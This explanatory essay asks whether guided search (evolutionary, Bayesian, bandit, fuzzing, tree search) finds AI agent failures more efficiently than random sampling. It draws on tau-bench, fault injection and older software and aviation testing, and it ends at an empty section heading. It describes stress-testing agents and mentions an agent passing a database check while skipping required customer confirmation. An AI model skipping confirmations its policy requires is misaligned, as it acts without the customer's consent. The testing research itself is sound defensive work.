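# Whether guided search beats random sampling for finding AI agent failures

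## How failure search works, and what counts as random or guided

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or issuing a refund, and carries them out by calling software tools. Failure search is the part of testing that looks for circumstances that make an agent go wrong. Testers cannot try every circumstance, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to try. The simplest rule is to choose at random. More elaborate rules, borrowed from software engineering and from the testing of aircraft and self-driving cars, use the outcome of each test to choose the next one. Software testers have long disagreed about whether the added complexity is worthwhile, and the dispute now extends to agents.

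### A booking agent under test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test bed in which an agent books, changes and cancels flights for customers of a simulated airline. The airline has 300 flights, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. The agent has a written policy to follow and thirteen tools for reading and changing the airline's database, and a separate language model plays the customer.

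Suppose the tester controls the customer's request, the state of the database, and which tool calls time out or return outdated data. Deliberately breaking the tools is called fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) does this by wrapping each tool in a small program that makes a random draw before every call. The draw determines whether the agent gets the normal response, an error message or an altered response.

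A configuration is one complete setting of everything the tester controls. In one configuration, for example, a customer wants to move a return flight two days earlier, the reservation holds three passengers, and the first flight search times out. The number of possible configurations grows quickly. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* that eight features with five possible values each give more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days to run at five seconds per test.

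### The search loop

Every method of failure search repeats the same four steps. The tester or a program chooses a configuration, runs the agent in it, checks whether the agent failed, and records the result. The agent is called the system under test, each run is a trial, and the check is the oracle. The loop stops when the budget of trials, tokens, money or time runs out.

For a booking agent, the natural oracle is the database. Yao and colleagues compare its final state with the state that the correct actions would have produced, and they also check that the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. The comparison is fast and objective, but it can pass an agent that failed or fail one that behaved correctly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by skipping the customer's explicit confirmation. Some injected faults can cause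 false failures. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) suppress a change to a reservation while the tool still reports success. Comparing databases alone could then record a failure even if the agent noticed the problem and told the customer the truth, so He and colleagues instead check whether the agent went on to treat the false report as fact.

Repeated trials of one configuration can also give different results, because the agent and the simulated customer both generate text partly at random. In experiments by Yao and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was only about 25%. Each configuration therefore has its own probability of failure, and one passed trial does not show that it is safe. Some configurations do seem safe. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose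 Chowdhury (2026) collected 824 trials of 70 airline scenarios, between 6 and 17 for each, and 24 of the scenarios never failed.

Testers should record enough about each trial to repeat it. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes one way to do this for tool faults. The random seed for each possible fault depends on the task, the step, the fault intensity and other factors, so a tester can replay the same schedule of faults. The agent may still behave differently in a replay, because the seed does not control the agent's own variation.

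### What counts as random sampling

Random sampling means drawing each configuration from a fixed distribution, without using the results of earlier trials. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) defines a random test generator by the set of possible inputs, a distribution over that set, and the number of draws. The draws are with replacement, so the same input may come up twice.

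The distribution matters a great deal, because the failure rate depends on it. Write D(x) for the probability of drawing configuration x, and f(x) for the probability that the agent fails in x. The failure rate is then

p = Σ D(x) · f(x),

summed over all configurations. The literature on conventional software often defines the failure rate more simply, as the share of all possible inputs that cause a failure. That is the special case in which every input is equally likely and each one either always fails or never does.

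Testers draw from at least three sorts of distribution. Uniform draws make every value of a parameter equally likely. According to *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026), testers fall back on them when they have no operational profile, a table of how often each class of input occurs in real use. How often a uniform draw produces a given kind of request depends on how the tester divides up the input space. A tester who splits "refund" into five varieties, without splitting the other requests, makes refunds five times as common relative to any other request.

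Draws that imitate real use take their frequencies from logs or expert judgement. If those frequencies are accurate, the results help the tester estimate how reliable the agent will be once customers use it. The fault-injection protocol in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is an example. It draws faults at random, but far from uniformly. When a fault occurs, the probability is 30% that it is a timeout, 25% a server error, 20% a rate limit and only 2% an empty response.

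A tester can also give a language model a fixed instruction, such as to write a booking request that an airline agent would find hard, and collect many independent answers. Nobody can write down the distribution these answers come from, but it stays fixed as long as the model, its settings and the instruction do. This is therefore also random sampling, however inventive the requests are. Using a language model does not by itself make a search guided. In the work of Sorokin and colleagues, a language model writes every request from a list of features, which another part of the system can choose either at random or by search.

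How often random sampling finds a failure depends on the distribution it draws from. Suppose the booking agent fails whenever a group asks for a cabin change and the seat lookup returns stale data, and never otherwise. With ten types of request and five tool conditions, uniform draws hit this combination once in 50 trials on average. If in real use one request in 100 is of this type and one lookup in 100 is stale, draws that imitate real use hit it once in 10,000. A language model whose prompt mentions group travel and unreliable tools might generate it in one draft out of five, while a model asked for "hard" cases might write only about angry customers and never generate it. None of these procedures uses earlier results. A guided search may therefore beat "random sampling" because the random baseline used a poorly chosen distribution.

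Adaptive random testing is a family of methods that falls between random and guided search. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes it as generating several random candidates and running the one farthest from the inputs already tried without failure. It doesn't consider how close any trial came to failing. Because each choice depends on earlier trials, the method is not strictly random sampling, though it uses far less information than most guided methods do.

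### What guided search adds

Guided search uses earlier results to choose the next configuration. Most versions need a fitness signal, a number that measures how close a trial came to failing. Such a number is often available when testing vehicles and aircraft. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles, as a common choice for collision avoidance. A pass-or-fail result is much less useful. The tutorial *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (Fontes, Gay and colleagues, 2022) advises against true-or-false scores because they offer almost no feedback for improving the next attempt. For the booking agent, a tester might count wrong tool calls that the agent later corrected, though it is an open question whether that count would guide the search towards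 real failures.

Six families of guided search recur in the literature on agents and its neighbours.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of configurations and favours those with the best fitness. It makes new ones by crossover, which mixes parts of two existing configurations, and by mutation, which changes a part at random. Crossover might combine the request from one near miss with the timeouts from another.

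Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that predicts the fitness of every possible configuration and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a configuration that looks promising or informative. The method suits trials that take a lot of time or compute, but its usual model, the Gaussian process, performs poorly when there are many parameters.

Reinforcement learning trains a second program to disrupt the agent step by step. At each tool call, for example, this program could use the conversation so far to choose whether the call times out, and it would receive a reward when the agent fails. According to Corso and colleagues, reinforcement learning handles chance events and long sequences well but may need many trials.

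Bandit allocation starts from a fixed list of scenarios and decides which to run again. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use a version called Thompson sampling, in which the program keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario and draws one value from each range. It weights each value by how serious a failure in that scenario would be, then runs the scenario with the highest weighted value.

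Coverage-guided fuzzing runs a program on mutated inputs, keeps those that reach code no earlier input reached, and mutates them again. It doesn't need a measure of how close an input came to causing a failure. To test an agent this way, a tester would need a substitute for code coverage, such as whether an input produces a new sequence of tool calls.

Finally, a language model can read the record of past trials and propose the next test. This differs from independent drafting because the prompt includes earlier results, though the model and most of the instructions may be the same. The model can work from the full transcript of a trial, so it does not need a numerical fitness signal.

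Many guided methods start with a random sample. The evolutionary loop of Sorokin and colleagues starts with a randomly sampled population, and the genetic algorithm of Fontes and colleagues has a default population of 20. A tester who could run only 20 trials of the booking agent, and used them all on a random initial population of that size, would have done only random sampling, even with a guided method.

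### The arithmetic of random sampling

Random sampling has the advantage that its performance is easy to predict. If each trial fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The mean wait for the first failure is 1/p trials. The number of trials needed for a chance c of at least one failure comes from setting the expression above equal to c and solving for n, which gives n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For p = 0.01 and a 95% chance, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is about 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For p = 0.001 and the same chance, the tester needs 2,995.

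| Failure rate p | Mean wait (trials) | Trials for a 50% chance | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

The number of trials a single search needs can be far from the mean. With p = 0.01, the mean wait is 100 trials, but a tester who stops there has a 63% chance of having seen a failure. Reaching 95% takes about 300 trials. Every tenfold drop in the failure rate requires roughly ten times as many trials, which is why Corso and colleagues call naive random search inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare.

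The formula also assumes that the tester draws a new configuration for each trial. Suppose one configuration in 100 always fails and the rest never do. Then 299 fresh draws have a 95% chance of finding a failure, while drawing one configuration and running it 299 times has only a 1% chance. Any single trial has a 1% chance of failing in both cases, but repeated runs of one configuration are not independent draws from the distribution.

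Researchers use two standard measures to compare search methods. The F-measure is the expected number of trials needed to reach the first failure, which for random sampling is 1/p, where p is the probability that a trial fails. The P-measure is the probability of at least one failure in a fixed number of trials, n, which for random sampling is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Huang, Sun and colleagues consider the F-measure more realistic when testing stops at the first failure to repair the fault, and the P-measure appropriate for automated testing. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) also divides a method's F-measure by 1/p. A ratio below 1 means that the method needs fewer trials on average than uniform random sampling.

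Neither measure counts failures after the first. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) criticizes the P-measure for this, because a test set that exposes one failure scores the same as a set that exposes fifty.

The two measures can also rank methods differently. In another invented case, a guided search finds a failure of the booking agent by trial 10 in half of its runs. In the other half, it gets stuck among near misses and never finds a failure. Its P-measure is 50% for any budget of 10 trials or more. Random sampling with p = 0.01 has a P-measure of about 10% at 10 trials, 39% at 50, 50% at 69 and 95% at 299. A tester with 50 trials should therefore prefer the guided search, while a tester with 299 should prefer random sampling. The F-measure makes the guided search look worse at any budget, because half of its runs never find a failure and the expected number of trials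 is infinite.

A general verdict for or against guided search would therefore mean little unless it specified the system being tested, the tester's aim and the budget. The aim may be to find a single failure, to find as many distinct failures as possible, or to estimate the failure rate. The budget has to cover choosing configurations as well as running the agent. The question is then for which systems, aims and budgets a method that uses earlier results finds more than one that ignores them, when both have the same budget.

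## The case for random sampling

Random testing long had a poor reputation among software engineers. In his 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers called it "probably the poorest methodology of all", because a random collection of tests has little chance of being close to the best one. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer quotes the passage in *Testing insights* and adds that random testing has since emerged as a useful technique. Its defenders accept that many random tests are wasted, but argue that choosing tests more carefully often gains little, or takes more effort than it is worth. In the 1980s they began to measure the difference between the two approaches.

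### Dividing the inputs into classes

The early argument was about partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes whose members should behave alike, then take some tests from each class. As with guided search, testers hope that knowledge of the program will beat random sampling, but partition testing is not guided search because it doesn't use the results of earlier trials.

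Suppose an airline's booking system accepts 1,000 different requests, of which 10 always fail and the rest never do. A tester can run 10 trials. If every request is equally likely to be drawn, each trial has a 1% chance of failing, and the tester has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one failure. A second tester splits the requests into 100 from groups and 900 from individuals, and draws five from each class. The second tester's chance of finding a failure depends on how the 10 failing requests are split between the two classes.

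| Location of the 10 failing requests | Failure rate, groups | Failure rate, individuals | Chance with partition testing | Chance with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from groups | 10% | 0% | 41.0% | 9.6% |
| 1 from groups, 9 from individuals | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| All from individuals | 0% | 1.1% | 5.4% | 9.6% |

The second tester uses half the trials on a tenth of the requests. The tester finds many more failures this way if they are concentrated in that small class, but wastes half the trials if the failures are all in the large class.

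Weyuker and Jeng's *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991) gives the general conditions under which partition testing does better than, worse than or as well as random testing. It also proves that partition testing can't do worse if all the classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests. When the classes are unequal, allocating trials in proportion to class size also guarantees this, which here means one trial for groups and nine for individuals. But in the most favourable case, the chance of finding a failure then drops from 41% to 10%, barely above random sampling. The larger gain requires giving the small class more than its proportional share of trials, at the risk of doing worse than random sampling if the failures are elsewhere.

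Two earlier papers had suggested that partition testing, which divides a program's inputs into classes and tests each class, seldom does much better than random testing. In *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), Duran and Ntafos simulated programs in which most classes of input almost never failed and a few almost always did. Random testing found failures nearly as often as partition testing, even though these conditions should favour partition testing. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions and again found mostly small differences. Partition testing did much better only when some classes had unusually high failure rates, and a tester needs a fairly good idea of where the faults are to define such classes.

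### Spreading the tests apart

Adaptive random testing instead assumes that failing inputs lie close together. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* cites several investigations in which they did, often forming a solid block or a narrow strip in the space of inputs. For example, writing "y ≤ 0" instead of "y ≤ 1" may cause failures along a strip of neighbouring values. If failures cluster this way, the neighbours of a passing test will probably pass too, so the next test should be far from it.

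Before each new test, the basic algorithm generates, say, ten random candidates and measures the distance from each one to every test already run. It then runs the candidate that is farthest from its nearest previous test. In the original experiments on 12 numerical programs containing deliberate errors, the algorithm needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure.

The distance calculations soon add up. With k candidates, choosing test number t takes k(t − 1) of them, so a run of n tests takes

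k · n(n − 1) / 2.

For ten candidates, that is 49,500 calculations for 100 tests and about five million for 1,000. Ten times as many tests require roughly a hundred times as many calculations, while random sampling requires none of these calculations.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, examined whether the method was worth the extra computing time. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 mutants, which are copies of a program with a small, automatically introduced fault. Their best-known example is a short program that classifies triangles. According to Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, one mutant of this program failed on about 15 inputs in a million. Arcuri and Briand found no statistically significant difference in the F-measure, the number of tests needed to reach the first failure, but adaptive random testing took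 47.7 minutes on average and random testing took 10.3 milliseconds.

For sets of 15 to 50 tests, adaptive random testing did slightly better than random testing on the P-measure, the chance of at least one failure in a fixed number of tests. But 50 random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a fault this rare, and doubling that chance would still leave it below 0.2%. Arcuri and Briand concluded that earlier studies had overstated the method's advantage by using faults that were unrealistically easy to trigger and by counting tests instead of measuring time.

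Meyer, whose group had developed a version of adaptive random testing for object-oriented programs, objected to the mutants. He argued that automatic changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, tend to resemble typing mistakes that a compiler or a simple test would catch, while the faults that matter come from errors in a programmer's reasoning. His group therefore tests only real software with the faults its programmers left in it. This is a good reason to doubt that mutants show how real failures cluster, but a weaker reply on computing time, since the distance calculations take just as long whatever the fault. Meyer agrees that total time is what counts, and acknowledges that his group's method took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find the first fault, even though it usually needed fewer tests.

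The penalty in that case was far smaller than in the triangle example, because it depends on how rare the failure is and how long each test takes. Arcuri and Briand calculated when adaptive random testing would break even, generously assuming that it halves the number of tests needed. For the triangle mutant, with ten candidates, running a test would have to take about 165,000 times as long as calculating a distance. If one test in 100 fails, the same formula gives a ratio of only 245. An AI agent trial lasting several seconds would easily exceed that ratio with any quick measure of distance. The more serious doubt for agents is whether failing configurations lie close together under any distance a tester can calculate.

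Biagiola and colleagues have since removed most of the computation. Their method represents each test as a sequence, such as characters or actions, and counts the short subsequences, or q-grams, in the tests already run. It then chooses the candidate that would make the q-grams most varied overall, as measured by entropy. It compares each candidate with the running count instead of with every earlier test, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of tests.

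In simulations with a failure rate of 15 in a million, the q-gram method needed about 6,200 tests to find a failure, while random testing needed 64,000. Random testing still finished sooner when each test took microseconds. When Biagiola and colleagues added a 10-millisecond delay to each test, the q-gram method took 42 minutes and random testing took 101. At a failure rate of 1%, however, random testing needed fewer tests and less time, with or without the delay.

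They also ran each method for eight hours on each of six web applications, repeating every run five times. Here they measured how many transitions between pages the tests covered, not how many failures they found. Random testing had the highest average coverage on the two simplest applications, though the differences were not statistically significant. The better of the two q-gram versions covered significantly more than random testing on three of the other four. Across all six applications, the best q-gram version covered an average of 86.4% of transitions, against 83.4% for random testing and 82.1% for the older distance-based method. The older method's calculations took so long that it ran only 1,162 tests on average, compared with 3,877 for random testing. The 2011 criticism therefore still applies to the original algorithm, but not to every way of spreading tests apart.

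### Random and genetic search for unit tests

Genetic search measures how close each trial came to its goal, which partition testing and adaptive random testing do not. *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?* (Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues, 2018) compared genetic search with random search on Java classes, which are units of a program that combine data with the operations on it. Both searches tried to cover as many branches as possible, where a branch is the true or false outcome of a condition in the code. Coverage is only a stand-in for finding faults, but it shows whether a search can reach the places where faults might be.

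Both searches ran inside the same tool, EvoSuite. An earlier experiment had found that EvoSuite's genetic search performed much better than Randoop, a separate random tool. Shamshiri and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to engineering. EvoSuite collects constants from the program's code and tries them as inputs, a practice called seeding, while Randoop does not. Without seeding, a random number or string will almost never match a particular value that the code checks for. Shamshiri and colleagues therefore gave their random search the same seeding. Researchers who replicated a driving-simulator study found a comparable flaw in how the original counted collisions.

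The study sampled 975 usable classes from 110 open-source projects and ran each search on each class 100 times, for two minutes each time. The genetic search covered 69.10% of branches on average, and random search with seeding covered 68.76%. A second evolutionary algorithm, modelled on chemical reactions, covered 68.87%. Random search without seeding covered 65.22%. Seeding added about 3.5 percentage points to random search, while replacing seeded random search with genetic search added only 0.3. If the experiment had included only unseeded random search, readers could have credited evolution with an improvement that came almost entirely from seeding the search with a list of constants.

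Genetic search and seeded random search did not differ significantly on 78% of the classes. Genetic search did significantly better on 114 classes and significantly worse on 103. These similar results are partly due to the sample, which included classes on which no method could show an advantage. The two searches had identical coverage on 648 classes. Many of these were so simple that both searches covered everything, and others probably contained code that neither could reach because it needed a database or web service that was missing from the experiment.

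Shamshiri and colleagues explain the rest by the kind of feedback that ordinary code provides. Suppose a branch runs only if a number equals 1. An input of 5 misses by 4 and an input of 2 misses by 1, so a genetic search can favour the 2 and move towards the target. They call this a gradient branch. If the program instead stores whether the number equals 1 as true or false and checks that value later, every wrong input gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the search. They call this a plateau branch. Checks on whether an object exists, or whether two references point to the same object, have the same problem.

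Of 11,632 conditions in the sampled classes, about 3,600 (31%) compared numbers in a way that could provide a gradient. Counting each condition's true and false outcomes as separate branches, the genetic search covered 5,037 gradient branches and random search covered 4,548. On plateau branches, which provide no gradient, random search covered more, with 3,817 against 3,508. Shamshiri and colleagues suggest that the genetic search kept varying existing tests, while random search kept producing new objects and new call sequences. If that is right, guidance does harm where there is no gradient, because it narrows the search without improving it.

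The comparison was somewhat unfair to the genetic search, because random search kept every test that covered something new, while the genetic search could lose such a test when it discarded the set of tests containing it. When Shamshiri and colleagues added an archive to preserve these tests, the genetic search did significantly better than random search on 163 classes and significantly worse on 75. More time also helped it a little. After ten minutes, without the archive, it covered 69.81% of branches, compared with 68.95% for random search. A well-built genetic search therefore has an edge, though even with the archive the two methods did not differ significantly on about three-quarters of the classes.

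### Monkey and its rivals on Android

Mobile app testing provides a third body of evidence. Monkey, a tool in Google's Android developer kit, sends an app random taps, swipes and other events, and it has proved hard to beat. Researchers have built many alternatives. Some model the app's screens and explore them systematically, and others analyse the code to find inputs that reach new parts of it.

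In *Automated Test Input Generation for Android*, Choudhary, Gorla and Orso (2015) ran Monkey and six other tools on 68 open-source apps. They gave each tool one hour per app and repeated every run ten times. They limited time because they thought some earlier evaluations were biased. For instance, the developers of two rival tools had compared their tools with Monkey after the same number of events, which ignores how long a tool takes to choose each event.

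Monkey, which chooses events at random, had the highest average coverage and triggered the most failures. Dynodroid, which also chooses events at random but favours those relevant in more contexts, came close to Monkey's coverage. Most of the tools reached their highest coverage within five to ten minutes, so a longer run would probably not have changed the ranking much.

Some tools lost to Monkey for reasons unrelated to their search strategy. SwiftHand, which found the fewest failures, crashed on many of the apps, probably because of a faulty software library. Choudhary and colleagues also couldn't get EvoDroid, the only tool based on evolutionary search, to run at all. Their experiment therefore shows that Monkey was the best tool available to a tester in 2015, but not that random events beat evolutionary search. The other tools could still be useful, since different tools often found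 different failures.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) filled part of this gap in *An Empirical Study of Android Test Generation Tools in Industrial Cases*. They ran testing tools, including the evolutionary tools Sapienz and Stoat, on 68 commercial apps with at least a million installations each. Monkey reached the most screens on 35 of the apps. It also covered the most methods, the named blocks of code that make up a program, on 22 of the 41 apps where they could measure this. But Stoat triggered the most distinct crashes on 23 apps, so the tool with the highest coverage did not always find the most failures.

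*Benchmarking Automated GUI Testing for Android against Real-World Bugs* (Su, Wang and Su, 2021) tested Monkey and five newer tools on 52 known, reproducible crashes from 20 open-source apps, rather than counting whatever crashes the tools turned up. Each tool missed between 54% and 71% of the bugs, and all six missed the same 18. No tool was consistently better than the others. Ape, one of the newer tools, uses random events from Monkey to avoid getting stuck in one part of an app.

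The most recent challenge, *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps* (2026), also builds on Monkey. It describes HybridMonkey, which combines random events with help from a language model when exploration stalls. HybridMonkey covered 44.1% more lines of code than Monkey, but much of that lead came from Monkey's poor distribution of events, which a tester can correct without any guidance. Monkey chooses points on the screen, so many of its taps land where there is nothing to press. Against a version that chooses among the actual buttons and fields, HybridMonkey's lead shrank to between 10.1% and 21.4%, depending on the measure of coverage. The remaining lead is still a real gain and counts against the view that random events alone are enough.

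Monkey's popularity is not good evidence for or against random sampling. *PADRAIG* (2026) calls random input generation very inefficient, and suggests that researchers keep comparing their tools with Monkey partly because it comes with Android and is easy to use.

### What random sampling does without

Defenders of random sampling argue from these comparisons that every more elaborate method relies on an assumption about where failures are. Partition testing depends on the tester having chosen useful classes, adaptive random testing on failures clustering, and genetic search on better scores leading towards the goal. If the assumption is wrong, the method can do worse than random sampling, as with the booking requests in the large class or the branches on a plateau. Random sampling needs a distribution to draw from, but it doesn't require any assumption about how one result relates to the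 next.

Random sampling also needs little tuning. Shamshiri and colleagues had to set five parameters before they could use the chemical-reaction algorithm, and they adjusted these one at a time with 100 runs for each setting. Random tools can have parameters too. *On the effectiveness of random testing for Android* (Patel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) calls the random tool Monkey "surprisingly effective" and examines how its parameters affect coverage. But a tester can usually start with the defaults, and has no optimizer whose settings might suit one program and fail on another.

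Choosing a random test takes almost no time. In the web experiments by Biagiola and colleagues, it took 0.02 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 seconds for the distance-based method. Running a test took only about four or five seconds, so most of the distance-based method's time budget went to choosing tests. Böhme and Paul have derived a general bound on how long a systematic method can spend on each test before random testing becomes more efficient.

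Finally, random trials can run at the same time, because none depends on the result of another. With 299 machines, a tester could run the 299 trials needed for a 95% chance of finding a one-in-100 failure in about the time of the slowest trial. A genetic search with a population of 20 can run 20 trials at once, but it needs their results to create the next 20, so it would take 15 rounds to run the same number of trials.

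## The case for guided search

The case for guided search is strongest for failures that need several things to go wrong together. Each extra requirement multiplies the number of trials that random sampling needs, but it may add only a few to a guided search that can measure how close each trial came to a failure. Random sampling works well when failures are common enough to turn up by chance.

### Six settings that must all be right

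Suppose a tester controls six settings in the booking agent's environment, such as the type of request, the number of passengers and the delay on a tool. Each setting has ten possible values, and the agent fails for only one combination. There are 10⁶ combinations, so random sampling needs a million trials on average to find the failure.

Now suppose that each correct setting visibly brings the agent closer to failure, perhaps by causing one more wrong tool call that the agent later corrects. The tester can hold five settings fixed, try all ten values of the sixth, and keep the value that brings the agent closest to failure. Repeating this for every setting takes at most 60 trials.

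| Settings that must be right | Random sampling (mean trials) | One setting at a time (most trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 |

With two settings, guidance still helps, but a tester might prefer to run 100 random trials overnight rather than spend a day devising a fitness signal. Chance variation in the agent's behaviour can also remove the advantage. If the tester has to run each value ten times to see which one brings the agent closer, the guided search needs up to 200 trials for two settings, twice the average for random sampling. For six settings it needs up to 600, still far below a million.

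If there is no sign of the failure until all six settings are right, guiding the search doesn't help. The other 999,999 combinations all give the same result, so testing them gives no reason to try one before another. Avoiding repeats would cut the average to about 500,000 trials, but a tester could do that by working through a shuffled list without looking at the results.

Guided search can also work without visible progress at every step. If the agent comes closer to failure only when both settings in a pair are right, the tester can search the settings in three pairs, which takes at most 300 trials.

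Guided search therefore has a large advantage when failures are rare and partial progress towards them is visible. Researchers have reported that it beat random sampling on some driving systems and language-model applications, but it has been tested longest on ordinary software, where crashes often happen without warning.

### How code coverage makes progress visible

Coverage-guided fuzzing treats reaching new code as progress. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* demonstrates this with a short function that crashes only on the input "bad!". The function checks the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one. A random four-character string made from 95 printable characters has about a 1 in 81 million chance of being "bad!". But any input that starts with "b" reaches the second check, so a coverage-guided fuzzer will keep it.

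The chapter compares two fuzzers that start from the word "good" and run 30,000 randomly mutated inputs each. The fuzzer without feedback got no further than inputs beginning with "b". The fuzzer with feedback kept "bo", then "baof", then "bad4u", which passes three of the four checks. The fuzzer with feedback came much closer to the crash, but neither fuzzer triggered it, and the chapter shows only one run of each.

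If the function had compared the whole string with "bad!" in a single step, coverage would have shown no progress until the crash. Some fuzzers, including Steelix and Angora, therefore also measure partial progress towards meeting a condition.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) applies the same principle to real programs. It adds a few instructions at each branch to record every jump from one block of code to another and roughly how often the jump occurs. If a mutated input produces a new jump, or a clearly different count, AFL adds the input to a queue for further mutation. It discards most other inputs. The mutations are largely blind, so nearly all the guidance comes from which inputs AFL keeps.

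*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) uses a program that reads images to illustrate why it matters which input a fuzzer mutates. The program might reject 90% of the mutations of a valid image, but 99.999% of the mutations of an invalid one. A mutation of a valid image would then be 10,000 times as likely to pass the first checks, so a fuzzer that keeps the first valid image it creates has a much better starting point for later mutations.

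*Technical Details*, an old description of AFL that is still on the website of its successor, AFL++, reports two tests on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. The first test started from a dummy text file that covered 163 jumps. Fuzzing without feedback raised the total to 265, while AFL's full method reached 2,597 after a similar number of executions. The second test started from a valid set of edits that already covered 717 jumps. Fuzzing without feedback reached 1,409, and the full method reached 2,040. Feedback therefore led to about 24 times as many new jumps in the first test, but only about twice as many in the second. The second test also left out AFL's random mutations, so the better starting file may not explain the whole difference.

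In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) varied the starting file but kept the mutations the same. They ran AFL for 24 hours at a time on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, with and without coverage tracking. Starting from an empty file, AFL found a median of 382.5 crashing inputs with tracking and none without it. Starting from a valid video, it found 102 with tracking and 5,000 without it.

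This is probably because a valid video already passes the checks that feedback would otherwise help the fuzzer get through. The size of the reversal is less certain, because many crashing inputs can come from one fault. In another program, AFL counted 57,142 crashing inputs as different, but Klees and colleagues traced them to nine fixes. With coverage tracking off, AFL can't use coverage to recognize repeats, so the 5,000 may include many. But the unguided fuzzer clearly went from finding nothing to finding crashes easily once it had a good starting file. Seeding similarly helped random search in Shamshiri and colleagues' experiment.

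Other comparisons show smaller gains. *CovFUZZ* (2024) reports 11% to 24% more code coverage than random fuzzing in tests of 4G and 5G software. In *BackREST* (2021), which tests web applications, coverage feedback left total coverage about the same but made the fuzzer faster, because the fuzzer stopped trying kinds of input that no longer reached new code. Combining coverage feedback with information about how input data moved through the application made the fuzzer 7.4 to 25.9 times as fast.

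### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

Simulated aircraft can provide miss distance, a more direct signal than software provides. Corso and colleagues divide the testing of such systems into three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes the system violate a requirement (falsification), finding the most likely failure under a model of the environment, and estimating the probability that the system fails.

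Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, so the search had no access to its internal logic.

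Each search begins with two aircraft in fixed positions. At every step of the simulation, the search chooses a seed for the random number generator, and the seed determines how the pilots fly when they aren't following an instruction from ACAS X. At the end of the encounter, the search receives a score of

Σ log p(xₜ) + R if there was a near mid-air collision, or

Σ log p(xₜ) − d if there was not.

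In these formulas, p(xₜ) is the probability density of the pilots' manoeuvres at step t, R is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance between the aircraft. The distance term steers the search towards collisions, while the probability terms penalise very unusual flying.

Lee and colleagues choose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a form of reinforcement learning. The search returns more often to openings that have led to high scores, sometimes tries new ones, and completes each encounter with random seeds. It can work without a distance measure by giving every encounter that ends safely the same penalty, but Lee and colleagues say a suitable measure can greatly speed it up.

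The researchers searched 100 starting situations, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They then compared tree search with random sampling of the pilots' manoeuvres, giving both methods the same computing time because tree search requires extra computation. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the computing time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the times tested.

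This is strong evidence that guidance helps when the starting situation is fixed. It is weaker evidence against random sampling in general, because a tester could also draw a new starting situation for every trial. Lee and colleagues quote a separate evaluation of a later ACAS X version, in which about 1.7 in 10,000 simulated encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. At that rate, random sampling would need about 5,700 new encounters on average to find one, which is manageable with a fast simulator. The versions differ, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a tester who wants to find any collision at all may not need tree search. Tree search is more useful for finding out whether a particular encounter could end badly and how that would most likely happen.

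Some of the failures were informative. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued its instructions but before the pilots responded, so one aircraft began to climb from below the other. When Lee and colleagues simulated three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a near mid-air collision. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and instructions to follow the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Many other failures involved manoeuvres so aggressive that Lee and colleagues considered them extremely unlikely in practice.

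A search can miss a collision, so finding none does not show that an encounter is safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) includes adaptive stress testing among current techniques and notes that such methods give no guarantees about a system's performance.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

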